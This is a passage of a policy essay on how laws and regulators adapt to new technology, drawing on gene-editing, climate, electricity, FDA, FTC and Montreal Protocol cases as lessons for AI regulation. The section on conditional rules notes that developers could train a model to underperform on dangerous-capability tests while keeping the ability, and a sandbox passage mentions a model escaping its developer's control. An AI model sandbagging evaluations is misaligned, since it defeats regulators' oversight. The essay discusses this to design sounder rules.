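| Correction | New law adopted in 2026, applying from 2028 | New rule in 2020, struck down in 2024 |
| Revision time | 8 years to adoption, 10 to application | About 15 years to the rule, and no lasting correction after 21 |

The dates are not strictly comparable, because USDA started its revision before gene editing was the main concern. Counting from the 2011 bluegrass decision would shorten the American time to the 2020 rule to nine years, and counting from the 2012 description of CRISPR would lengthen the European time to adoption to 14 years.

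Surprisingly, rewriting a European law took no longer than changing an American rule that needed no vote in Congress. One likely reason is that the European law kept products off the market, which gave large seed companies a strong reason to press for a new one. The American rule let many edited products through, so their developers had little to complain about. Delegated authority let American regulators correct the rule, but it did not make them hurry, and the correction was easier to undo than a statute would have been.

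The effects on farming are much harder to compare. American farmers plant engineered varieties on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and cotton land. EU farmers grow one engineered maize, mostly in Spain. These figures and the two laws are not enough to show that Europe's definition kept the technology out.

But the European definition can't explain all of this. The EU approved engineered crops under its 1990 directive until 1998, when several governments began blocking new approvals. It approved no more until 2004, although the definition had not changed. Many Europeans had lost trust in food regulators after the mad cow disease crisis of 1996, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering, and supermarkets were removing engineered ingredients from their products. Since 2004 the EU has authorised dozens of engineered crops for import, mainly as animal feed, while national governments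 have kept resisting cultivation. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes the near absence of these crops from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market. GMWatch campaigns against the technology, but its explanation fits this history.

The law may also have influenced public opinion. European labels showed shoppers which foods to avoid, while the United States had no compulsory national label until 2022. Comparing the two shows how each definition went wrong, but Europe and the United States differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much harm either definition caused or prevented.

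### Defining a thing by how it is made

Defining a crop by the process used to make it had advantages in 1990. Regulators knew little about what engineered plants would do, but they could ask a developer which method it had used, and for transgenic plants a laboratory could usually check the answer. The definition began to fail when a new method produced plants that looked the same as conventional ones. The American trigger failed for a similar reason, because pest DNA was only a sign that a developer had used the early methods. AI laws that classify models by their training compute also define them by how they were made.

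A definition based on what a plant does would follow the risk more closely, but writing one requires knowing which traits are risky. USDA's 2020 system drew on more than 30 years of reviewing engineered crops, experience that a new regulator would not have had.

Canada provides a better test of that approach than the EU or the United States. Since the 1990s it has regulated plants with novel traits regardless of how breeders produced them, so a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop can need approval too. This avoided the argument about whether editing counts as mutagenesis, but Canadian breeders have complained that they can't easily predict which traits the government will consider novel.

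## Regulators that stretched old mandates to new technology

Agencies often respond to a new technology with whatever statute they already have, as USDA did when it used plant-pest law to oversee engineered crops. If this approach works well, a government could cover much of AI through existing regulators, which need little lead time because they already have staff and legal powers.

Freeman and Spence describe how cautiously agencies stretch old mandates when Congress stops updating the law. They expected the resulting policies to be quite durable if they survived in court, because a gridlocked Congress would struggle to overrule them. Their two main examples, climate rules and electricity markets, have since turned out very differently.

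### Greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act

Congress last overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990. Much of the act concerns substances that harm people who breathe them, whereas carbon dioxide does its damage by warming the planet. But in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases fit the act's broad definition of an air pollutant. Many people expected Congress to write a new law specifically for climate change instead, but a bill that the House passed in 2009 failed in the Senate.

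That December the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases from new vehicles endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding required the agency to set emission standards for cars. The car industry promised not to challenge the standards if the final version stayed close to the proposal.

Once the EPA regulated a pollutant from cars, another part of the act required permits for factories and other fixed sources that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of it a year. Those thresholds suited conventional pollutants, but sources emit far more carbon dioxide, so millions of small sources, including apartment complexes and modest farms, would have needed a permit for the first time.

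The EPA did not want this power, so it raised the threshold to 100,000 tons, arguing that the original numbers led to absurd results. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency can't replace a number Congress has written into a statute. The Court still let the EPA control greenhouse gases at plants that needed permits anyway for other pollutants. Those plants produced 83% of the greenhouse gases from fixed sources, only slightly less than the 86% the EPA had aimed to cover.

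The EPA's plan for existing power plants was much bolder. The Clean Air Act bases their standards on the "best system of emission reduction". In a 2014 proposal, the EPA counted measures elsewhere on the grid as part of that system, such as running gas plants more and coal plants less, or helping customers save electricity. The EPA also had to deal with a drafting mistake from 1990, when Congress enacted both the House's and the Senate's conflicting amendments to the same clause, one of which seemed to rule the plan out. Freeman and Spence thought the EPA could win on both points, but warned that judges might ask what limits its interpretation had.

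The Supreme Court suspended the final rule in 2016, before it took effect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it held, by six votes to three, that shifting electricity generation away from coal was a major question that required clearer permission from Congress. The decision mattered less in practice than in law, because cheap gas and renewable energy had already cut power plant emissions to the rule's 2030 target by 2019.

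In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* notes that the agency relied solely on a new reading of the law and left the scientific questions unresolved. The EPA cited *Loper Bright* and its own court defeats in 2014 and 2022 to argue that it lacks clear authority over global climate change, according to Hogan Lovells' *EPA finalizes landmark rescission of 2009 GHG endangerment finding for motor vehicles*. In September EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed repealing the rest.

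Massachusetts, California and others sued over the endangerment finding in March. Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on 19 November. The challengers can rely on the 2007 ruling and point to a contradiction that Chemnick (2026) describes in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*. The Justice Department wants the Supreme Court to stop Boulder, Colorado, from suing oil companies, partly because, it argues, the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases.

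If the courts accept the EPA's new reading, a later president can't simply restore the finding under *Loper Bright*. The EPA built its climate programme and has now dismantled much of it without a new statute, but rebuilding it might require one.

### Electricity markets under a law from 1935

The Federal Power Act requires prices for wholesale electricity and for sending power between states to be "just and reasonable" and not unfairly discriminatory. When Congress wrote this requirement in 1935, most people bought electricity from a local monopoly that owned both the power plants and the wires. For about sixty years, federal regulators set each company's prices based on what its service cost.

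The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then used the same words to let companies charge market prices, reasoning that a competitive price is also just and reasonable. Congress helped in 1992 by letting FERC order utilities to carry other companies' power, and in 1996 FERC made the owners of transmission lines open them to rivals on equal terms. But Congress never explicitly authorised market prices.

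In 2000 and 2001, wholesale electricity prices in California rose to more than fifty times their usual level, partly because sellers withheld power to create shortages. An appeals court still accepted market prices in principle. FERC eventually decided that sellers could profit from a shortage but not cause one, and in 2005 Congress told it to police manipulation with rules borrowed from securities law. Among the examples Freeman and Spence studied, this was the only one in which Congress settled an agency's dilemma.

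FERC did worse when it needed more jurisdiction. It wanted independent regional bodies to run the grid but couldn't force utilities to join them, so it used its power over mergers and market pricing to pressure them. It had no say over where companies built power lines, and no reading of "just and reasonable" could give it one, because the 1935 act left that decision to the states. A companion law did give FERC this power over gas pipelines. In 2005 Congress granted it a limited power to overrule states that held up important lines, but four years later an appeals court held that this power did not apply if a state rejected a line outright. Congress extended the power to cover rejections in 2021.

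FERC's market reforms have lasted far better than the EPA's climate rules. Companies sold power plants and reorganised around open markets, so many would now resist undoing the reforms. Administrations of both parties also broadly supported competition, while climate rules became a partisan issue.

### Tobacco, and when judges accept a new reading

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes. By law, drugs include anything other than food that is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and the agency had evidence that manufacturers designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine for its effects. Cigarettes fitted the wording well, but in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that under that authority the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, since it could never find them safe. Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965,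 all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. It gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, tries to explain why the tobacco claim failed and the greenhouse gas claim succeeded seven years later. He argues that when a law's text is unclear, judges consider whether Congress is able to legislate on that subject. They reject a new reading that would displace a working legislative process, but may tolerate one as a second-best solution if Congress seems deadlocked.

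The theory doesn't explain *West Virginia* well. By 2022 Congress had been deadlocked on climate for well over a decade, and the majority counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar schemes against the EPA. A change of judges is a simpler explanation, since only one of the five justices behind the 2007 decision was still on the Court. The 2007 case was also unusual because states and campaigners were forcing a reluctant EPA to act, so it is weaker evidence of how judges treat an agency that seeks new power on its own initiative.

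### A car without a driver

American car safety standards define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how this applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Less than three months later, the agency replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver.

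NHTSA couldn't solve every problem by reinterpreting "driver". The brake standard required a foot-operated control, which software couldn't use even if it counted as the driver. Google would have needed a new rule or an exemption, and an exemption normally covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA didn't adapt its crash protection standards to vehicles without manual controls until March 2022.

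Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. The agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These powers help it find and correct dangerous software on the road, but they don't amount to the driving test that states give human drivers. No federal standard specifies how well a computer must drive.

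### Software as a medical device

In 1976 Congress defined a medical device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article intended to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA reads this to include software, even when it is sold without equipment. In 2018 it authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, and it has since authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI.

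The law treats a medical device as finished when it goes on sale. An important change can require another review, which poorly suits software that developers keep improving. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot program that assessed software companies instead of each product. In September 2022 it concluded that it couldn't fully adopt this approach without a new law. That December, Congress gave it a narrower power to approve a company's plan for future changes in advance, so changes that follow the plan need no new review.

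The FDA's jurisdiction also depends on a product's intended use, which the agency judges largely from the maker's claims. An AI system sold to diagnose cancer is plainly a medical device, but a general chatbot may not be, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### The FTC, from data security to AI

The FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices is broader than any of these definitions. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Since 1994, the statute has defined a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

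In the early 2000s the FTC began to pursue companies that broke their promises to protect customers' data. From 2005 it also treated poor security as unfair even when a company had made no promise. The hotel group Wyndham challenged this after hackers had broken into its systems three times and stolen payment details from more than 600,000 customers. An appeals court sided with the FTC in 2015. Three years later, another court threw out an order against the medical laboratory LabMD because it required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the company had to do. The FTC can therefore bring cases under a vague statute, as long as the orders it issues are specific.

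The commission has applied the same reasoning to AI. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away its main method of getting customers' money back. It can write general rules, but it must follow a special procedure from 1975 that is slower than ordinary rulemaking.

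In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI accuracy. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would treat it as deceptive to secretly steer a system towards goals that users did not request and would not expect, such as an ideological aim. Errors caused by technical limits would not count as deceptive, but false claims about how often they occur might. A developer could avoid liability by prominently telling users what its system is designed to do.

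The proposal also warns that complying with a state law doesn't excuse hidden steering, and suggests that federal law may override a state law that requires such steering. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which may make developers liable for discrimination by their customers. Arnold & Porter expect companies to object that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy" or "ideological objectives", and that deciding what a model should say is protected speech. States could reply that a developer can obey an anti-discrimination law and tell its users that it is doing so.

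By October the FTC was also investigating safety. It confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that it had subpoenaed both companies in a consumer protection inquiry that began that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

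Within four months, the FTC used one old phrase both to oppose ideological steering and to investigate safety. The phrase is flexible enough to let the agency retreat, too. In December 2025 it cancelled its own year-old order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. How the phrase applies to an AI company depends heavily on who runs the commission.

### Can consumer law reach frontier AI?

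The FTC can probably deal with some risks from the most advanced AI. A developer may well be deceiving customers if it advertises safeguards it doesn't use, or conceals an incident that makes its safety claims misleading. The FTC can also demand internal documents now, while Congress is still debating whether to create an AI regulator.

Suppose instead that a company trains a dangerous model, never sells it and makes no public claims about it. Thieves steal the model and use it to attack hospitals. The FTC could argue that the company's weak security was likely to injure consumers who had no way to protect themselves. Wyndham's customers were also victims of criminals, so the argument has some basis. But those customers had given Wyndham their card details, whereas the hospitals' patients had no dealings with the AI company. A judge might well see this argument as an attempt to use consumer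 law to control AI development generally, and require clearer permission from Congress.

Even if the FTC won, it could not require every developer to get a licence or pass a test before training a model. It could impose detailed duties on one company through an order or a settlement, but usually only after something had gone wrong. The old clause applies to frontier developers mainly through what they sell and what they tell the public.

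### Stretching a mandate without deference

The end of judicial deference threatens these older successes less than one might expect, because the courts did not rely on deference to reach them. In the 2007 climate case, the majority thought the definition of a pollutant was clear. The judges in Wyndham's case interpreted the statute for themselves. In 2016 the Supreme Court reversed a lower court and upheld a FERC rule on paying customers to use less electricity, and said it did not need to defer to the agency.

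FERC should still have considerable freedom, because *Loper Bright* gives "reasonable" as an example of a word that leaves an agency discretion. NHTSA defines "driver" in its own regulations, which it can amend. Congress strengthened the FDA's reading of "device" in 2016 by excluding certain kinds of software from the definition, which implied that other kinds belong in it. An agency is in a weaker position if it needs a narrow statutory term to cover something quite different, as the FCC would if it tried to control AI through telephone law.

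The agencies that succeeded mostly had a broad standard and judges willing to let them apply it to new facts. They also had specialists who could design a workable scheme and see when to retreat. FERC abandoned a standard design for electricity markets after widespread opposition. The EPA received 2.5 million comments on its first carbon standard for new power plants, then withdrew it and proposed separate limits for coal and gas. Industry support helped with car emissions, but it wasn't essential, since the FTC won when Wyndham fought it.

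The successful agencies also pursued old goals in new ways within industries they already oversaw. FERC regulated utilities, NHTSA regulated cars, and the FTC had power over hotels that mistreated their customers. The FDA failed when it tried to regulate tobacco, an industry that Congress had handled separately. The EPA already regulated power plants, but it lost when it tried to influence which kinds of plant produced the country's electricity. No federal agency has general authority over companies that develop AI, so an agency that wanted to control how they train models would be in a position more like the FDA's with tobacco.

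### The objection from democratic consent

Some critics want judges to read old statutes narrowly so that Congress, which voters elect, has to make the important decisions. Freeman and Spence reply that agencies are more accountable than they look, because they answer to the president, consult the public, and face hearings and budget threats from Congress. It also isn't clear that a narrow ruling makes Congress act. When a lawyer assured an appeals court that Congress would respond to a ruling on greenhouse gases, Judge David Sentelle told him that no sentence beginning "Congress will surely" was very convincing. Congress took nine years to respond to the tobacco ruling, and more than four years after *West Virginia* it still hasn't set carbon limits for power plants.

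The critics have a stronger case when an agency's decision is hard to undo. Freeman and Spence accept that climate and electricity rules influence investments that last for decades, which leaves a later Congress with fewer choices. Wallach warns that extreme reinterpretations could make a statute meaningless and leave its interpreter effectively unconstrained. With AI, one administration could use the FTC's old clause to punish a developer for weak safeguards, and the next could punish the same developer under it for restricting its model too much, without Congress voting on either policy.

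The FDA's experience with software suggests a way to limit this problem. The agency applied its old law where it fit, ran a public trial of a different approach, and reported that it needed new authority. Three months after the report, Congress granted it a limited power to deal with one of the main difficulties.

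## Mandates built to be revised, and their record

A legislature can plan for change when it writes a mandate, instead of relying on later reinterpretation of an old statute. It can set a broad goal and let an agency fill in the details. It can also schedule reviews, make powers expire unless it renews them, or write rules that take effect only when something measurable happens. Some AI laws passed since 2023 contain clauses like these, but most of the useful evidence on how they work comes from older fields such as air pollution, medicines and finance.

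### Broad goals with delegated detail

The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit common air pollutants to levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The agency sets the limits and can change them by rule as scientists learn more. In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that Congress had given away too much of its power.

Pierce (2020) argues in *Delegation, Time, and Congressional Capacity* that Congress usually does badly when it writes the details itself. A 1938 law required regulators to keep the price of natural gas "just and reasonable". In 1978 Congress replaced this standard with permitted prices for a dozen categories of gas. A severe shortage followed, then a huge surplus, and prices ranged from 45 cents to $9 for the same amount of energy. Congress also ordered power stations and factories that could burn coal or oil to stop using gas because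 it believed gas was running out, but gas soon became plentiful and oil became scarce.

The acid rain programme of 1990 seems a fair counterexample to Pierce's remark that he knows of no detailed command from Congress that turned out to be wise. Congress wrote a national cap on power stations' sulphur dioxide into the statute, and emissions fell at a much lower cost than most people had predicted. But Congress fixed only the total, and let companies decide who would cut by trading permits. The cap was also hard to correct. When the EPA later wanted deeper cuts, a court ruled that it couldn't cancel permits the statute had granted.

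Delegated authority lets an agency revise its rules but doesn't require it to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, could have replaced its light-water reactor rules decades before it did.

### Scheduled reviews

Every president from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton told agencies to re-examine their old rules, with little visible result. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for programmes that did re-examine their rules. They reserved the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which somebody committed in advance to reconsidering the policy from scratch and somebody gathered new evidence for that review.

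Of the 32 federal initiatives they examined, five qualified. The researchers excluded more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out its plan and changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept one. Other agencies met only part of this test. The road safety regulator, for example, published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule it had changed as a result.

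The five that qualified covered air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal, so it may have missed some.

The air quality programme is the most developed. Congress required the EPA to review each standard by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, but the EPA has rarely met this schedule. It finished reviews of the standard for particulate matter, or soot, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, at intervals of six to ten years. It left the limit for lead unchanged from 1978 to 2008, then cut it by 90%. Several reviews began only after lawsuits led courts to order them.

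The reviews achieved a good deal even when they were late. The EPA at first measured all the particles floating in the air. When studies linked illness more closely to the small ones, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. So the agency could correct what it measured as well as how much it allowed. Congress had helped by funding a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particle pollution accounts for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. The reviews also led the EPA to relax some standards for other pollutants.

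These reviews probably happened because of the lawsuits. Anyone can sue the EPA for missing a deadline in the Clean Air Act, but nobody could sue an agency for ignoring its own policy statement.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident and recommends changes in response, rather than reviewing aircraft safety on a schedule. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board can't order the regulator to act, but the authorities have carried out more than 80% of the over 10,000 recommendations it has made across all kinds of transport.

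In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. That seems sensible, since an agency has reasons to conclude that it was right the first time. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed the reviews. Some officials said they couldn't afford to revisit old rules when they barely had the money to write new ones.

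Two of the three researchers helped organise a follow-up conference in 2016. Its report, IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), extends the discussion to driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. One of the talks, Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes adaptive licensing of medicines. The regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but only for the patients who stand to gain the most. It then tracks their outcomes and changes the licence accordingly.

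The FDA has run a similar scheme since 1992, in which a company can sell a drug if it promises to finish testing it afterwards. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished trials, and that 35 of the 104 had trials past their planned completion date. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry. Three months after the report, Congress let the FDA require the trial to be under way before approval. An AI regulator that allowed early release in return for later evidence would need a similar power.

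### Sunset clauses and regular reauthorisation

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier like that this would reverse the burden of proof by making supporters of an AI rule show that it had worked.

Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, want Congress to revisit its regulatory statutes regularly, though they think it would be foolish to give every statute the same expiry date. An agency that stretches an old statute to a new problem, as the EPA did with climate change, may act in a way that the current Congress would not support.

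Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within five years 36 American states had one. Results varied, and in some states the reviews cost about as much as they saved, or more. In Texas, which has one of the stronger versions, a commission with its own staff reviews most agencies every 12 years, and the state has abolished about 40 of them outright. But in 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state medical board. The lieutenant governor had held up the bill to force a special session, partly about which bathrooms transgender people could use. The board survived, but its renewal had been used as leverage in a dispute unrelated to medicine.

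Congress more often uses a weaker device, the authorisation of appropriations, which sets out how long it expects to fund a programme. The committees that know the subject are supposed to revisit the programme before that period ends. House and Senate rules forbid spending on programmes whose authorisation has lapsed, but the rules are enforced only if a member objects, and apparently nobody does.

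The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts lapsed authorisations of appropriations every year. It found 971 in 2019. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447, about 50% more, and links 512 of them to $494 billion of spending for the year. In its 2024 report, CBO found that 49% had lapsed at least ten years earlier, and the oldest in 1980. An agency keeps its legal powers when this kind of authorisation lapses, so the count shows how many times Congress had planned to revisit a programme and didn't finish doing so.

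Congress does renew some laws reliably. It has renewed the fees that drug companies pay to the FDA every five years since the 1990s, usually with small improvements. Before the 1997 renewal, auditors calculated that the agency would lose the equivalent of 700 full-time staff if the fees lapsed, which would have slowed approvals for the whole industry. If the main farm law lapses for long enough, farm policy reverts to provisions from 1938, which hardly anybody wants. In 2015 Congress let the Export-Import Bank's authority lapse for five months, during which the bank could service existing loans but not make new ones. Congress attached several reforms when it renewed the authority.

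In these cases the default (what happens if nobody acts) was painful to people with influence but not disastrous. Adler and Walker propose designing defaults this way on purpose. Under their proposal, if the Clean Air Act lapsed, existing rules would stay in force but the EPA could not issue new rules or permits, so both environmental groups and companies would want Congress to act.

Pierce agrees with them about the problem but expects the remedy to fail. Pierce thinks Congress is too polarised to rewrite expiring statutes, so powers over air quality or immigration would lapse without replacement. Between 1996 and 2017, Congress used its fast procedure for cancelling agency rules only once. It has used the procedure far more since then, mostly just after a change of president, but cancelling a rule is much easier than rewriting a statute.

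A programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists supports Pierce's view. Its authority was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the industry's main trade group wanted it renewed, but one senator blocked a quick vote. The programme lapsed, and Congress had still not renewed it two years later. Inspectors could no longer require about 3,200 high-risk sites to keep a security plan.

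A sunset clause would be risky for an AI regulator if a lapse freed companies from oversight, because companies that disliked the regulator would only have to block the renewal bill. The clause would be safer if a lapse also hurt the companies, for example by halting approvals of new models. But a company with an approved model might then welcome a lapse that kept competitors out.

Renewal can also make a temporary power permanent. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. At the first renewal, it added some reforms and made 14 of the 16 permanent. This was hardly a failure, since legislators did reconsider the provisions. But a renewal may involve little reconsideration, as in 2011, when Congress extended the other provisions by replacing one expiry date with another.

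### Sunrise clauses and conditional rules

A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition holds, such as the regulator having enough expertise to enforce it. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of a rule about the documents that AI companies publish with their models. The rule would achieve little if nobody at the agency could evaluate those documents.

The European Union did something similar in its 2017 law on medical devices. The law required companies to use a new product database only after the Commission had confirmed that the database worked. The Commission had planned to have it ready in 2020, but the first parts became compulsory only in May 2026. Companies did not have to use an unfinished system, but the public waited six extra years for the information.

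A legislature can also pass a conditional rule, which takes effect only when AI development meets a measured trigger, such as a model reaching a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. Leicht thinks such rules are elegant in theory but work badly in practice. A vague trigger, such as the judgement of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure what the law requires. Developers can manipulate a precise trigger by training a model to score low on the test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect. Leicht also sees little political reward in passing a law that may do nothing for years.

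An American car safety rule gives some support to the point about manipulation. In 1984 the transport secretary ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. To escape the order, carmakers spent millions of dollars lobbying for belt laws. More than 30 states passed them, but many of the laws fell short of the federal criteria, and the order took effect. The lobbying still did some good because belts save lives, whereas a developer that hides what its model can do produces no such benefit.

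Leicht's objection about measurement applies to almost any rule that treats dangerous AI differently from ordinary AI. A law that takes effect at once must also draw a dividing line, using today's tests. A conditional law at least leaves time to improve the tests. The legislature could also use a crude trigger only to start an inspection, so that a false alarm would do little harm. It could also require developers to prove that a model is below the line, and let the regulator run its own tests, including after extra training to bring out hidden abilities. That would make cheating harder, though a regulator could still miss something.

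A law that costs companies nothing today should also attract less opposition. Adler and Walker mention a similar argument that sunset clauses may make a law easier to pass because opponents expect it to be temporary. Leicht accepts that conditional rules can suit subjects that voters aren't watching. Voters are now watching AI, so legislators would probably have to combine a conditional rule with something that takes effect immediately.

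Some triggers are nearly impossible to manipulate. Under a "hammer" clause, a strict rule takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress gave the EPA a series of deadlines to set treatment standards for different groups of hazardous waste. If the EPA missed a deadline, companies would be banned from burying untreated waste in that group. The EPA mostly met these deadlines, although it has missed a great many others.

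### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on real customers, on a small scale and under supervision, sometimes with certain rules suspended. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 that has been widely copied. In its first two rounds, 146 companies applied and 41 ran tests. About 90% of the companies that finished the first round moved towards a wider launch. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, later found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a company raised over the next two years by about 15%.

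Investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval. Neither result measures whether the regulator learned enough to correct its rules, which matters more for a mandate.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a related scheme for new technology, in which it promised not to take certain action against a company over a particular product. It made its first such promise in 2017 to Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning to judge applicants. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes.

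Sandboxes also work only if a small trial carries little risk. If a lender's software makes mistakes during a test, a limited number of borrowers suffer and the lender can compensate them. But an AI model that escaped its developer's control could do serious harm even in a small test.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an international treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Its modest first version required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998, according to the EPA's history *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. The negotiators expected scientists to learn more, so they created one procedure for changing the limits and another for adding chemicals.

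The parties can change the limits on a listed chemical by an adjustment, following the steps in *Article 2* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Expert panels first assess the evidence. Every country must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

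An older text published by UNEP has a different voting rule, which required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. That gave more weight to the countries that consumed the most. The parties have therefore also changed the procedure for making revisions.

Adding a chemical requires an ordinary treaty amendment, which countries have to ratify. The parties have adopted five, listed in UNEP's *Amendments*, and have made adjustments at seven meetings.

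| Change | Procedure | Agreed | In force | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CFC phase-out by 2000 instead of a 50% cut | Adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 |
| Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform added | Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 |
| CFC phase-out moved forward to 1996 | Adjustment | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 |
| HCFCs, early substitutes for CFCs, added | Amendment | November 1992 | June 1994 | 19 |
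| HCFC phase-out moved forward by ten years | Adjustment | September 2007 | May 2008 | 8 |
| HFCs, later substitutes for CFCs, added | Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 27 |

Within about five years of signing a treaty to halve their use of CFCs, developed countries had agreed to stop almost all of it by 1996. They did this through two changes to the treaty, and did not have to ratify either one.

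The last amendment was much harder. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate, and some governments argued that an ozone treaty was the wrong place to control them. According to UNEP's timeline, the parties talked for six years before they agreed in 2015 even to work towards an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, the next year. Each earlier amendment has 197 ratifications, but the Kigali Amendment had only 173 in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Madagascar became the 174th party to ratify in August, as IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change as 174th country to ratify* (2026) reports, but 24 of the treaty's 198 parties had not ratified almost ten years after the Kigali meeting.

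So the treaty's limits on the use of listed chemicals changed quickly, but the list itself changed slowly. An AI treaty with the same design could lower a compute threshold within a year, but it might take ten years to cover a kind of system its drafters had not thought of.

The treaty succeeded partly for reasons other than the procedure. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some could profit from selling the substitutes. Developed countries also set up a fund to help developing ones pay for the change. Adjustments would probably have been far more contentious without these advantages.

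### What flexibility costs

Rules that may change or expire make it harder for companies to plan. Congress repeatedly let a tax credit for wind power lapse before renewing it, and new installations fell by 93% in 2000, 73% in 2002 and 77% in 2004. Although the credit was a subsidy rather than a regulation, a company deciding whether to build an expensive testing laboratory would have the same worry about a safety rule that might expire. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing.

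Each review also gives the best-funded side another chance to win. The FDA's fee law passes smoothly partly because the agency negotiates the terms with drug companies before Congress votes. Pierce cites a study of the 15 rules that Congress cancelled in 2017, which found no principle that explained the choice. Pierce suspects that a few powerful interest groups had complained. Campaign groups with small budgets may be right to fear having to win the same argument every five years.

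A later government can use a flexible procedure to undo what an earlier one did, and a quick revision may be easier to attack in court. In 2024 the EPA tightened the soot standard by reopening its 2020 decision instead of completing a full new review. In November 2025, under a new president, the EPA asked a federal court to throw out the tighter limit, arguing that skipping the full review had been unlawful.

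Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislatures will write adaptive AI laws at all. Legislators would have to pay for evaluators, commission studies and explain revisions that look like backtracking, while voters reward visible action. I think this pessimism is about right for keeping the laws up to date, but excessive for writing them. Legislators can easily promise a future review, since somebody else will probably have to pay for it. Dozens of states passed sunset laws, and Congress added the five-year air quality reviews as a last-minute detail in 1977.

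### Building the staff before the powers

A government could also start by hiring staff, learning to test AI and getting access to information, and add binding powers later. It would have less to revise because it would not yet have decided what to require of companies.

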